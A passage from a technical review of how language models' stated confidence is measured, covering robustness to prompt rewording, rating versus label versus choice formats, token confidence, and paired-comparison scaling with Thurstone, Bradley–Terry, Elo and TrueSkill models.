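In the main test, Xia and colleagues reworded only the instruction to answer, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Verbal confidence had an average robustness of 0.986. They then tested seven versions of the request for confidence itself. Some changed the numerical range or replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". Two used a list of 13 phrases, from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain", and the researchers converted the chosen phrase to a number. Across the seven versions, robustness fell to 0.913.

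A model that always states 0.95 would score a perfect 1, so both figures are less impressive than they look. A robustness of 0.913 means an average standard deviation of 0.087, or almost nine points on a scale from 0 to 100. In Dai's experiments, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered only about 12 points. When a model's ratings are that close together, a nine-point change can be larger than most of the differences between answers.

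Occasionally the change is much larger than the average. In one example, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters was asked to name the element with the symbol Ti. It gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings, but its stated confidence was 1 five times and 0 five times.

Xia and colleagues compared pairs of requests for a model's confidence. Ratings agreed better when the requests differed in numerical range or in a word such as "certainty" than when the model answered one with a number and the other with a phrase. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less consistent than larger ones, especially when the phrases appeared as lettered options.

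Similar questions about confidence also seem to involve many of the same parts of a model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified internal components that contribute to inflated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Across three rewordings of the confidence question, six to eight of the ten most influential components stayed the same.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that stated confidence is robust to paraphrasing and numerical format. They tested GPT-4o mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The Brier score stayed at about 0.33 to 0.35 across four paraphrases. Across numerical formats (0 to 1, 0 to 20, 0 to 100 and 0% to 100%), it stayed between 0.34 and 0.36, and the ECE between 0.38 and 0.41.

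These overall scores are weaker evidence of robustness than correlations between individual ratings, because the model could give high ratings to different answers under two formats and still have the same Brier score and ECE. But changing the numerical format did little to correct the model's poor calibration. The 0–20 scale that Dai recommends had the same ECE as the 0–100 scale.

### Changing the response format

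Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence in individual answers across three response formats, using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model received 500 questions from each of six groups: PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure subjects, difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, school arithmetic from GSM8K, easier MATH problems, and harder MATH problems. This gave 15,000 combinations of model and question.

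| Format | What the model could reply |
|---|---|
| Rating | A whole number from 0 to 100 |
| Label | Certain, fairly confident, somewhat unsure, mostly guessing or no idea |
| Choice | Answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass |

The standard for treating confidence as one stable quantity, set before the experiment, was a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats. All three pairs fell far short, with correlations of +0.126 between rating and label, −0.069 between rating and choice, and +0.247 between label and choice.

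If ratings and labels were equally reliable measures of the same underlying confidence, their correlation of 0.126 would also be the reliability of each. The attenuation formula would then limit the correlation of either with correctness to at most √0.126, or about 0.35.

The models' choices also contradicted their ratings. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − 2(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero whenever p is above two thirds. A model with a 90% chance of being right should therefore answer. The models gave a rating of 90 or more in 13,121 of the 15,000 cases, but passed in 26.8% of those.

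Part of the disagreement arises because the ratings are crowded together. If the ratings had only two levels, with 87.5% of answers at the higher one, even a finely graded measure that agreed with them perfectly could reach a rank correlation of at most 0.57. The real ratings had more levels, but the crowding might still have been enough to keep their correlation below the 0.60 standard. It probably doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.126, and it doesn't explain the low correlation between labels and choices.

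Passing also depends on how heavily a model weighs losing points, so two equally confident models can choose differently. Zong and colleagues found that announcing a payoff for abstaining strongly affected whether models answered. But risk aversion would have to be extreme to explain these results. A model with a 90% chance of being right would pass only if it weighed a loss at least 4.5 times as heavily as the scoring rule does. Models this small may also have failed to apply the scoring rule at all.

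All the models came from one family, and the 7-billion-parameter base model used almost no labels except "certain" and "no idea". The results are good evidence that the three formats are not interchangeable in small Qwen2.5 models. They provide little evidence about GPT-5 or Claude, which may spread their ratings more widely and follow a scoring rule better.

### Low calibration error with poor resolution

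Ghosh and colleagues also compared verbal confidence with two other signals on a matched set of 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. They converted the five verbal confidence labels to probabilities. One of the other signals was internal and came from a classifier that used the model's activations before it answered to predict whether its sampled answers would disagree. The other was the actual agreement among ten sampled answers.

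| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal classifier | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbal confidence had the lowest ECE but half as much resolution as agreement among answers. Resolution, a term in Murphy's split of the Brier score, is large when accuracy varies a lot between confidence levels. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question group, verbal confidence never exceeded 0.50. It stayed close to overall accuracy, which was low.

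The ECE is low in large part because Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the ratings separately for each combination of model and question group. Without recalibration, ratings of 90 or more would have been far too high on questions that the models answered correctly 28% of the time.

Recalibration also affects resolution, because the corrected values partly reflect how hard each group is. The rank correlation between verbal confidence and the internal signal rose from 0.086 before recalibration to 0.83 after it, mostly because of differences in difficulty between groups. All three signals can benefit from those differences, so the advantage of agreement among answers may be even greater within a single group.

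### The prompt behind token confidence

Comparisons between verbal and token confidence also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they calculated its token confidence. That text was either the bare question or the original prompt, which had produced the answer by asking for a short guess and a probability. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset combinations.

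| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC, token | AUROC, verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Original prompt | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Token confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than verbal confidence does with the original prompt, but worse with the bare question, even though the answers are identical. The AUROC of token confidence was higher with the original prompt than with the bare question in all 20 combinations.

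With the bare question, the ECEs of verbal and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average, regardless of which was higher. Switching to the original prompt changed this gap by an average of 0.287 in one direction or the other, and in eight combinations it clearly reversed which signal was better calibrated. Changes in opposite directions canceled out, so the average gap with direction included was almost the same in both contexts, at 0.124 and 0.126 in favor of token confidence. Token confidence was low after the bare question, which tended to suit datasets with low accuracy, and high after the original prompt, which could suit those with high accuracy.

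Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short answer. Adding it to the plain question moved the AUROC gap from 0.153 in favor of verbal confidence to 0.019 in favor of token confidence. This is probably because chat models often reply to a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a short answer improbable whether or not it is right. Also asking for a probability barely changed how token confidence ranked the answers.

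The effect of context was at least as large in four bigger models (up to 72 billion parameters) but weaker in base models. For most models, it was also much smaller when they chose among lettered options. The experiment doesn't measure the reliability of verbal confidence, which stayed fixed throughout. But the results mean that any claim that one signal beats the other holds only for a particular prompt.

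### Confidence in supplied answers

Kim and Kang isolated verbal confidence by supplying the answer and having the model add only the probability. On TriviaQA, they compared two accepted forms of the same right answer, the dataset's main form and the first alternative on its list. Confidence was 0.114 higher for the main form, which was also the form the models had used more often in their own answers.

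Whether the answer was right made less difference. Across the datasets, a right answer received only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The right answer had higher confidence in 32% of pairs, equal in 46% and lower in 22%. Counting ties as half, it was rated higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models could still give low ratings, since answers taken from unrelated questions received 0.183 on average.

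The verbal AUROC of 0.70 for the models' own answers is much higher than this 55%. AUROC compares answers to different questions, so a model can score well by stating higher confidence on easy questions. This doesn't help when both answers belong to the same question. The models also stated about as much confidence in their own wrong answers as in their right ones.

Xia and colleagues show that confidence based only on question difficulty can score well on ECE and AUROC. In a simulation, they set confidence equal to the chance of answering each question correctly, regardless of the answer given. The ECE was 0.01 and the AUROC was 0.83, but sensitivity was zero.

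Their results for real models are consistent with this. The sensitivity of verbal confidence was between 0.03 and 0.08 on the four datasets. It was 0.089 when one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, and 0.084 when both were right or both wrong. For P(True), which uses the probability that the model judges an answer to be true, the corresponding figures were 0.347 and 0.231. These models' stated confidence therefore seems to depend much more on the question than on the answer.

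### Which changes matter

For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a close paraphrase on the same scale largely preserved the order of the ratings. For the open models that Xia and colleagues tested, switching between numbers and phrases mattered more than changing the numerical range, particularly in models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. In Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, ratings, labels and choices barely agreed. The studies seem to conflict mostly because they changed different things in different models. None compared ratings, labels and choices answer by answer in a frontier model, so it's unknown whether frontier models would be more consistent.

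Rewording also does little to correct overconfidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Every model remained overconfident when a differently phrased question asked for a percentage, and the result changed by less than 10 points for four of the five models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating a rise in confidence from tone or framing as inflation unless confidence also becomes more closely associated with correctness.

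Anyone who sets a confidence threshold, including one for token confidence, should therefore test it with the exact prompt and response format they will use. In Kim and Kang's experiment, a threshold of 0.5 would have been far above the average confidence for the bare question and well below the average for the original prompt, even though the answers were the same.

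## How paired comparisons produce a scale

A confidence rating reflects both how sure someone is and how they use the scale. If two people feel equally sure of an answer, one may rate it 70% and the other 90%. Language models also change their ratings when researchers change the limits of the scale. Psychologists had the same problem with ratings of handwriting, essays and the seriousness of crimes. One of their solutions was paired comparison, in which a judge sees two items and says which has more of some quality.

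### Why order is enough

Suppose a lenient examiner gives two essays an A and a B, and a severe examiner gives the same essays a B and a C. They disagree about both grades but agree that the first essay is better. *Grading examinations using expert judgements from a diverse pool of judges* explains that the judges' internal standards cancel out as long as each judge is consistently harsh or lenient.

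Paired comparisons also remove the effect of any rating habit in which a stronger impression gets a higher number. If f is a judge's rule for turning an impression x into a rating, then f(x_A) is greater than f(x_B) exactly when x_A is greater than x_B, so the choice between A and B doesn't depend on f. But the judge must apply the same rule to both items. For example, an examiner who is harsh only on untidy handwriting will still put some essays in the wrong order.

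Advocates of the method often add that people are better at comparing than at rating. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) examine this claim in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* and note that there is little research on the technique in educational assessment. Private standards cancel out in paired comparisons whether or not the claim is true.

Language models sometimes judge items more accurately by comparing them than by rating them directly. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked six open-weight models how hard medical exam questions are for human candidates. The models' pairwise choices predicted the real difficulty better than their direct ratings did. In an earlier study that they cite, ChatGPT-3.5's comparisons of reading questions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with real difficulty, against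 0.18 for its ratings. But direct ratings from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, did about as well as the best combination of signals from the open models.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that models that grade other models' answers are better at comparing answers than at scoring them individually. GPT-4.1-nano scored 480 responses, and 61% of its scores were exactly 0.85. When two scores differed, their order agreed with GPT-5's grading in 73.6% of pairs. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because Sood derived the comparisons from the scores themselves. About 40% of the pairs were therefore tied, and counting each tie as half an agreement lowers the figure to 64.1%. Comparing scores afterwards cannot recover a difference that they never captured, so the judge has to see both answers together to detect it.

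### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

A list of choices can at best put items in order, but Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, also wanted to measure the distances between them. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalls asking students which of two offenses was more serious, because he found this more interesting than asking which of two weights was heavier. Their answers gave a table of the proportion of students who chose each offense over each other offense, and he looked for a theory that would fit the whole table.

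The solution, published in 1927 in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the observation that a judge who compares the same two items repeatedly doesn't always choose the same one. Thurstone concluded that an item makes a slightly different impression each time. If S_A and S_B are the typical impressions that items A and B make, the impressions on one occasion are

a = S_A + e_A

b = S_B + e_B

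where e_A and e_B are random errors with a normal distribution. The judge chooses A whenever a − b is above zero. This difference is also normal. Its mean is S_A − S_B, and its variance is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r·σ_A·σ_B

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two errors and r is the correlation between them. Thurstone described five versions of the law. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the errors are uncorrelated and have the same standard deviation, which becomes the unit of the scale. The variance of the difference is then 1 + 1 = 2, so

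P(A over B) = Φ((S_A − S_B)/√2)

S_A − S_B = √2 · z(P(A over B))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is its reverse. If a judge chooses A 76% of the time, A lies one unit above B.

The first formula is the formula linking AUROC to d′, with S_A − S_B in place of d′. Each curve now describes repeated impressions of a single item instead of the evidence behind many right or wrong answers.

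Equal errors are a strong assumption. If the judge's impression of B varies twice as much as the impression of A, a win rate of 76% corresponds to a distance of about 1.6 units instead of 1, because more noise means a larger gap is needed to produce the same win rate. The errors can also be correlated. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both items, while a contrast effect makes one item look worse when the other looks good.

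Researchers can test the assumptions on their own data. In *Psychophysical Analysis*, Thurstone suggests calculating the distance between A and B through several other items, comparing both with C, then both with D, and so on. If the assumptions hold, the distance should be the same each time. *An Empirical Study of Three Psychophysical Methods* applied Case V to handwriting specimens and found that the proportions calculated from the scale differed from the observed ones by less than 0.03 on average.

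### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength π and predicts the winner from the two strengths:

P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

In the Bradley–Terry model, an item with four times the strength of another wins 80% of their comparisons. Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*). It forms the basis of the Elo ratings used in chess.

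Most researchers work with the score x, the natural logarithm of π. The model then becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(x_A − x_B))

ln [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = x_A − x_B

so the difference between two scores is the log-odds that the first item wins. The only change from Case V is that a logistic curve replaces the normal one. The logistic curve has heavier tails, which makes upsets between distant items slightly more likely, and it is easier to compute.

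To find the scores, a researcher looks for the values that make the observed results most likely. If w_ij is the number of times that item i beat item j, the likelihood is

L(x) ∝ Π P(i over j)^(w_ij) · P(j over i)^(w_ji)

where the product runs over all pairs that the judge compared. With only two items and eight wins out of ten for A, L is P⁸(1 − P)². It is largest when P is 0.8, which puts A above B by ln 4, or about 1.39.

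Both models assume that every comparison has a winner. If the judge may call two items equal, the simplest fix is to count half a win for each. Another is to add a threshold, so that the judge declares a tie when the difference between them is too small to notice. Ameli and colleagues found that a single threshold fitted a large set of human votes on chatbots poorly, with errors above 10% for ties. Letting the threshold vary between pairs of chatbots greatly reduced those errors.

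### Three items on one scale

Suppose a judge prefers A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 7 of 10. Either model can predict how often the judge will prefer A to C.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply, so odds of 8 to 2 for A over B and 7 to 3 for B over C give odds of 56 to 6 for A over C, a probability of 0.90. Thurstone's model adds distances instead. The distance between A and B is √2 × 0.842 = 1.19 and the distance between B and C is √2 × 0.524 = 0.74, so A and C are 1.93 apart, and the probability for A over C is Φ(1.93/√2) = 0.91.

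| | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, Case V |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from B to A | 1.39 | 1.19 |
| Distance from C to B | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Distance from C to A | 2.23 | 1.93 |
| Predicted share of wins for A over C | 90% | 91% |

The distances differ because the models use different units, but their predictions are nearly the same. Telling the models apart here would take a very large number of comparisons.

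Three items have three pairs but only two independent distances, so the third pair can be used to test the scale. Thurstone described the test as erasing some of the proportions from the table and seeing whether one can reconstruct them from the theory. If the judge preferred A to C only 50% of the time, the reconstruction would fail badly, and changing the spacing of the items wouldn't help. Any model that predicts choices from the difference between two scores requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B, which is 80% of the time. If C usually beat A, the three would form a circular triad, which no single ranking can fit.

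How strongly a misfit counts against a single scale also depends on the number of comparisons. If A beats C in 5 of 10 comparisons, the best single Bradley–Terry scale for all three results predicts that A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 53% of the time and A beats C 67% of the time. If a single scale did describe the judge, chance alone would produce a misfit at least this large about 6% of the time, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive. The same percentages from 100 comparisons per pair would practically rule out a single scale.

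### Zero points, connections and unbeaten items

Adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A score of 2.23 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other items' scores. The scores have no natural zero, so researchers must choose one, for example by giving one item a score of zero or by making all the scores sum to zero.

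The unit also depends on the judge. If one judge's impressions are twice as noisy as another's, the distances between the same items come out half as large. One language model's scores may therefore be more spread out than another's either because the answers differ more in its judgment or because it chooses more consistently.

The comparisons must also connect all the items, directly or through other items. Suppose a judge compares A with B and C with D, but never compares A or B with C or D. Raising the scores of A and B by the same amount wouldn't change the predictions for either pair, so the data can't show whether B ranks above C. Comparing B with C would connect the two groups, but the distance between the groups would depend on that pair alone.

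Comparing every pair of items is laborious. *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* notes that 20 items require 190 judgments, and 100 items would require 4,950. A connected subset of the pairs is often enough. A model is most useful then, because an item's share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to meet, and the Bradley–Terry model accounts for their strength. Xiong and colleagues cite a study of language models as judges in which win shares and Bradley–Terry gave almost identical results with all comparisons, but Bradley–Terry did slightly better with a subset.

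Judges can also rank several items at once, as *Paired comparison methods* (2007) describes for exam scripts. Ranking five items yields ten comparisons, but a ranking forces those comparisons to be consistent, so it can't reveal circular triads.

If an item wins every comparison, the best estimate of its score is infinite. Suppose A beats B 10 times out of 10. The likelihood is 0.62 when A is 3 points ahead, 0.94 at 5 points and 0.9995 at 10 points, and it keeps rising without reaching a maximum. Thurstone's formula fails in the same way, because z(1) is infinite.

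The usual solution is regularization, which pulls extreme scores toward the rest. A simple version adds half an imaginary win to each side. If A won all 10 comparisons with B, it then has 10.5 wins to B's 0.5, and the distance is ln 21, or 3.04. Adding a whole win to each side gives ln 11, or 2.40. The data show that A is ahead, but the estimated distance depends partly on how much the researcher chooses to add.

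If a judge always follows the same ranking, the top item beats all the others, the second beats all but the first, and so on. These choices reveal the order of the items but not any of the distances between them, because both models estimate distance from how often the judge is inconsistent.

### Comparing confidence in people

Psychologists have used the same approach to study how sure people are of what they see. In the confidence forced-choice task, a person makes two decisions and then says which is more likely to be right. *Modeling Perceptual Confidence and the Confidence Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Mamassian and de Gardelle, 2022) describes a typical version with moving dots. The person sees a cloud of dots drifting slightly to the left or right of a reference direction and says which. They do the same for a second cloud, then choose the decision they feel more confident about.

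The researcher then separates the chosen decisions from the declined ones and plots a curve for each group, showing the share of "right" responses against the direction of the dots. The curve is steeper when people distinguish left from right well. In one simulation, the slope was 1.01 for all decisions and 1.47 for the chosen ones. If people chose between decisions at random, the curves for chosen and declined decisions would be the same.

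The task has no rating scale, so people don't have to remember what a "3" meant an hour earlier. But they still have to remember how sure they were of the first decision while making the second, and it's unclear whether this is easier. General overconfidence also cancels out within one task because it affects both decisions equally.

The task can even pair different kinds of decisions, such as a visual one and an auditory one. Mamassian and de Gardelle cite their earlier experiments of this type as evidence that people represent confidence in a "common currency" rather than in task-specific units. Separate ratings wouldn't show this as directly, since someone might use the rating scale differently for each task.

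Their model resembles Thurstone's. It measures the evidence behind each decision by its distance from the criterion, in units of the person's sensory noise. Confidence noise, with standard deviation σ_c, then blurs this evidence before the person compares the two decisions. For given sensory evidence, the chance of choosing the first decision is

P(first) = Φ((Q₁ − Q₂)/(√2 · σ_c))

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the average confidence evidence for the two decisions, with a negative sign if it points against the decision the person made. This is Case V with σ_c as the noise. Suppose the evidence is 1.5 for the first decision and 0.5 for the second. A person with a σ_c of 0.5 would choose the first 92% of the time, and a person with a σ_c of 2 would choose it only 64% of the time.

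The model also allows for a confidence boost, information that affects the confidence judgment but not the decision, for example from further thought about the stimulus. Boost improves the choices and noise worsens them, so very different combinations of the two can produce similar choices. In one simulation, a σ_c of 0.1 with no boost produced about the same choices as a σ_c of 1.71 with the maximum boost. Estimating boost and noise separately requires stimuli of several difficulties and at least about 1,000 pairs.

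Confidence efficiency combines confidence noise and confidence boost into a single number, which takes less data to estimate than the two separately. It is 1 for an ideal observer whose confidence uses exactly the evidence behind the decisions, and 0 for someone whose confidence choices are random. When Mamassian and de Gardelle reanalyzed an experiment with 15 people, they found an efficiency of about 0.5 and no clear sign of a boost. Efficiency is a ratio of variances, whereas the M-ratio is a ratio of standard deviations, so an efficiency of 0.5 corresponds to an M-ratio of roughly 0.7. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison because it rests on one experiment.

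Unlike meta-d′, the model can handle a mixture of easy and hard stimuli. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* extends the approach from forced choice to ordinary ratings, with the same advantage.

### Biases that remain

Some people tend to choose the first decision, or the second, regardless of the evidence. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* notes that randomizing the order keeps this habit from favoring one kind of stimulus. The habit still makes the choices less accurate, and in Mamassian and de Gardelle's simulations, a stronger preference for one position lowered measured efficiency. However, *Confidence in incomplete visual search*, in which people looked for a small target in two successive displays, found no such preference.

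Random order can't remove a bias toward one kind of decision. Someone who overestimates their hearing but not their sight will choose decisions about sounds too often. In a mild case from the reanalyzed experiment, people were relatively overconfident about clouds whose dots moved in widely varying directions, apparently because they didn't fully allow for the extra noise. *Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence* reports that even when performance on the decisions was matched, people's confidence favored evidence that fitted their built-in expectation of slow motion.

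People can also be consistently wrong. In the experiments reported in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, staring at one stimulus distorted how people saw the next. Their confidence followed what they reported seeing, not what was on the screen. For this reason, Mamassian and de Gardelle define confidence as a person's estimate that they would make the same decision again. This equals the chance of being right only if the person's perception is unbiased.

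### No absolute chance of being right

Even unbiased comparisons don't measure how likely any answer is to be right. In the example with three items, the judge has a 90% chance of preferring A to C. If the items are answers and the judge picks the one it is more sure of, A could still be wrong.

To turn scores into probabilities, a researcher has to grade some of the answers and fit a second curve, such as

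P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βx))

Here α sets the zero point, which the comparisons lack, and β converts their unit. Take the Bradley–Terry scores from the example, with C at zero, and let β be 1. If α is −1, the three answers have a 77%, 46% and 27% chance of being right. If α is 3, the chances are 99%, 98% and 95%. The comparisons are identical in both cases, but a user should check all three answers in the first case and could perhaps rely on them in the second. Sood also concludes that comparisons alone are not enough when a decision depends on an absolute safety threshold.

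## Asking a model which of two answers it is more sure of

A ranking from paired comparisons is enough to decide which answers to keep and which to check, though it doesn't give the probability that any answer is right. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, were the first to build such a ranking from a language model's own confidence, a method they call relative confidence estimation. Their results show what the method can do, but not how well it works on current models, because newer models have replaced the five they tested.

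### Pairing the questions

The model first answers every question in a test. A program then pairs each question with several others chosen at random from the test. For each pair, the model receives both questions, its answers to them, and the prompt "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" It must choose one of the two.

Drawing 15 opponents for each of the 250 questions gives 3,750 comparisons, about 12% of the 31,125 possible pairs. Each question appears in 30 comparisons on average, because it also serves as an opponent for other questions. The two answers in a comparison always belong to different questions, so the model's choice can depend on the questions as well as the answers.

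### Elo and TrueSkill

Shrivastava and colleagues tried three ways of turning the choices into scores. One was the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the comparisons at once. Another was the Elo rating, which comes from chess and processes the comparisons one at a time. Every question starts with a score of 1,000. If s_w is the current score of the winner and s_l that of the loser, the update is

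P = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_l − s_w)/K))

s_w ← s_w + K · (1 − P)

s_l ← s_l − K · (1 − P)

P is the winner's chance of winning, calculated from the scores before the comparison, so an expected win changes the scores little and an upset changes them a lot. These formulas follow the paper's algorithm rather than the equation in its main text, which swaps the two scores and would make the higher-rated question more likely to lose.

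Suppose question A beats question B, and both have 1,000 points, so P is 0.5. With K at its default value of 400, A gains 400 × 0.5 = 200 points, which leaves A with 1,200 and B with 800. A then loses to C, which still has 1,000. Based on their scores, C had only a 0.24 chance of winning, so C gains 304 points and A falls to 896. If A had lost to C first and then beaten B, it would have finished with 1,104 points from the same two results.

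Chess federations also divide by 400 in the exponent, but they usually multiply by a number between 10 and 40, so one game changes a rating much less. With a multiplier of 400, the latest comparisons can outweigh the earlier ones. Bradley–Terry scores don't depend on the order of the comparisons.

The third method, TrueSkill, keeps a normal distribution for each question instead of a single number. The mean estimates the question's score, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty of that estimate. With the default settings, every question starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. A first win against another new question raises the winner's mean to about 29 and lowers its standard deviation to about 7.2, while the loser's mean drops to about 21. As the standard deviation shrinks, later results move the mean less. TrueSkill predicts winners with a normal curve, as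 Thurstone's model does.

### The selective accuracy curve

Shrivastava and colleagues judged the scores mainly by selective answering, which means keeping the answers with the highest confidence and withholding or checking the rest. If A(c) is the accuracy among the share c of answers with the highest confidence, plotting A(c) against c gives the selective accuracy curve. The area under it is the average accuracy over all possible cutoffs:

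area = ∫₀¹ A(c) dc

Suppose a model gives five answers and four are right. The table shows how the area and the AUROC depend on where the wrong answer ranks.

| Rank of the wrong answer | Accuracy of the top 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Area | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.80 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Third | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| First | 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.54 | 0 |

A wrong answer at the top of the ranking lowers the accuracy at every cutoff, while one at the bottom lowers it only at the last cutoff. The area therefore gives the most weight to the answers with the highest confidence, whereas AUROC weights all ranks equally.

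The area also depends on accuracy. If the order is random, the expected area equals the model's overall accuracy a, and on a long test a perfect order gives a(1 − ln a). For a model that is right 95% of the time, the area therefore ranges from 0.95 for a random order to 0.999 for a perfect one. At 40% accuracy, it ranges from 0.40 to 0.77. When researchers average the area over several tests, hard tests have the most influence on the differences between methods.

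The area and rank-based measures can give conflicting results on the same answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared two signals from GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement among sampled answers had a higher rank correlation with correctness than stated confidence did (0.31 against 0.21), but stated confidence had a better (lower) area under a curve of error rates (0.30 against 0.44). With 50 questions, both differences could be due to chance.

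### Results on five models

The main experiment used 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice tests. Eight of the tests were MMLU subjects, such as law and college chemistry. The others included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), medical exam questions and three tests of what the study calls commonsense reasoning.

Two other methods, direct rating and self-consistency, served as baselines for the comparisons. In direct rating, the model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 in a single response. In self-consistency, the model did this 15 times at a temperature of 0.7, and a program combined the results into one answer and one confidence score. The table gives averages over the 14 tests, using TrueSkill scores for the comparisons.

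| Model | Area, direct | Area, self-consistency | Area, comparisons | AUROC, direct | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
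| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Shrivastava and colleagues report that comparisons increased the area by an average of 3.5 points over direct ratings and 1.7 points over self-consistency. The gain over direct ratings ranged from 1.1 points for Claude to 6.1 for Llama. These figures use the best scoring method for each model, which favors comparisons slightly. With TrueSkill for every model, the average gains would be 3.5 and 1.6 points.

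The evidence that comparisons order answers better than direct ratings is convincing, because both methods scored answers from the same prompt. On college chemistry, Llama's area rose from 0.585 to 0.751. Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. The study cites earlier work in which GPT-4 gave half of its answers a confidence of exactly 0.9, whereas a score built from 30 comparisons can take many more values.

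But the comparisons also used 15 extra calls per question, and more calls can improve ordinary ratings too. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), the average AUROC of stated confidence on three mathematics tests rose from 0.71 with the fewest samples to 0.81 with the most. Combining stated confidence with agreement among the sampled answers raised the AUROC to 0.88.

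Self-consistency is therefore the fairer baseline, and the evidence that comparisons do better is much weaker. Comparisons beat self-consistency by 1.7 points on average, but more than half of that gain comes from Llama. Self-consistency had a higher AUROC than comparisons for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude. Comparisons have the higher average AUROC across all five models (0.753 to 0.741), but self-consistency has the higher average when Llama is excluded (0.733 to 0.727).

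The area also depends on the quality of both the confidence and the answers, since self-consistency can choose a different answer from the model's first one. Llama's self-consistency scores had a much higher AUROC than its direct ratings but almost the same area, and on college chemistry the area was lower (0.486 against 0.585). The most likely explanation is that the answers chosen from the 15 samples were right less often. Some of the comparisons' advantage in area may therefore come from better answers. Better answers don't explain Llama's AUROC result, but Llama is only one model.

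Comparisons were weakest on the commonsense tests. Self-consistency had the larger area in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test, including all five on CommonsenseQA. With 250 questions per test, a difference of a point or two on a single test means little, but the pattern is fairly regular.

### More calls and written reasoning

Shrivastava and colleagues also varied the number of calls, giving self-consistency the same number each time. With 5, 10 and 15 calls, comparisons beat self-consistency in area by 0.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points for GPT-4o, and by 2.2, 3.2 and 4.9 points for Llama. GPT-4o apparently gained nothing more after 10 calls. The researchers attribute such limits to noise in the model's choices, but random noise should average out with more comparisons, unlike errors that the model repeats.

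Asking GPT-4o to explain its choices lowered the area under the curve from 87.2% to 86.8% and made each call more expensive. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers.

### Scores that are not probabilities

The last step of the method stretches the scores to run from 0 to 1:

scaled score = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

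The scaling always gives the least confident answer a score of 0 and the most confident a score of 1, so the scores aren't probabilities, though they look like them. Even if a model answers all 250 questions correctly, one of its answers gets a 0. The scaling doesn't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't affect the area or the AUROC, but it does matter when someone compares the scores with accuracy.

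*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) makes this mistake. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of less competent people to overestimate themselves more. The study tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages and used Elo and TrueSkill to turn their confidence comparisons into scores. It then scaled the scores and subtracted accuracy to measure overconfidence.

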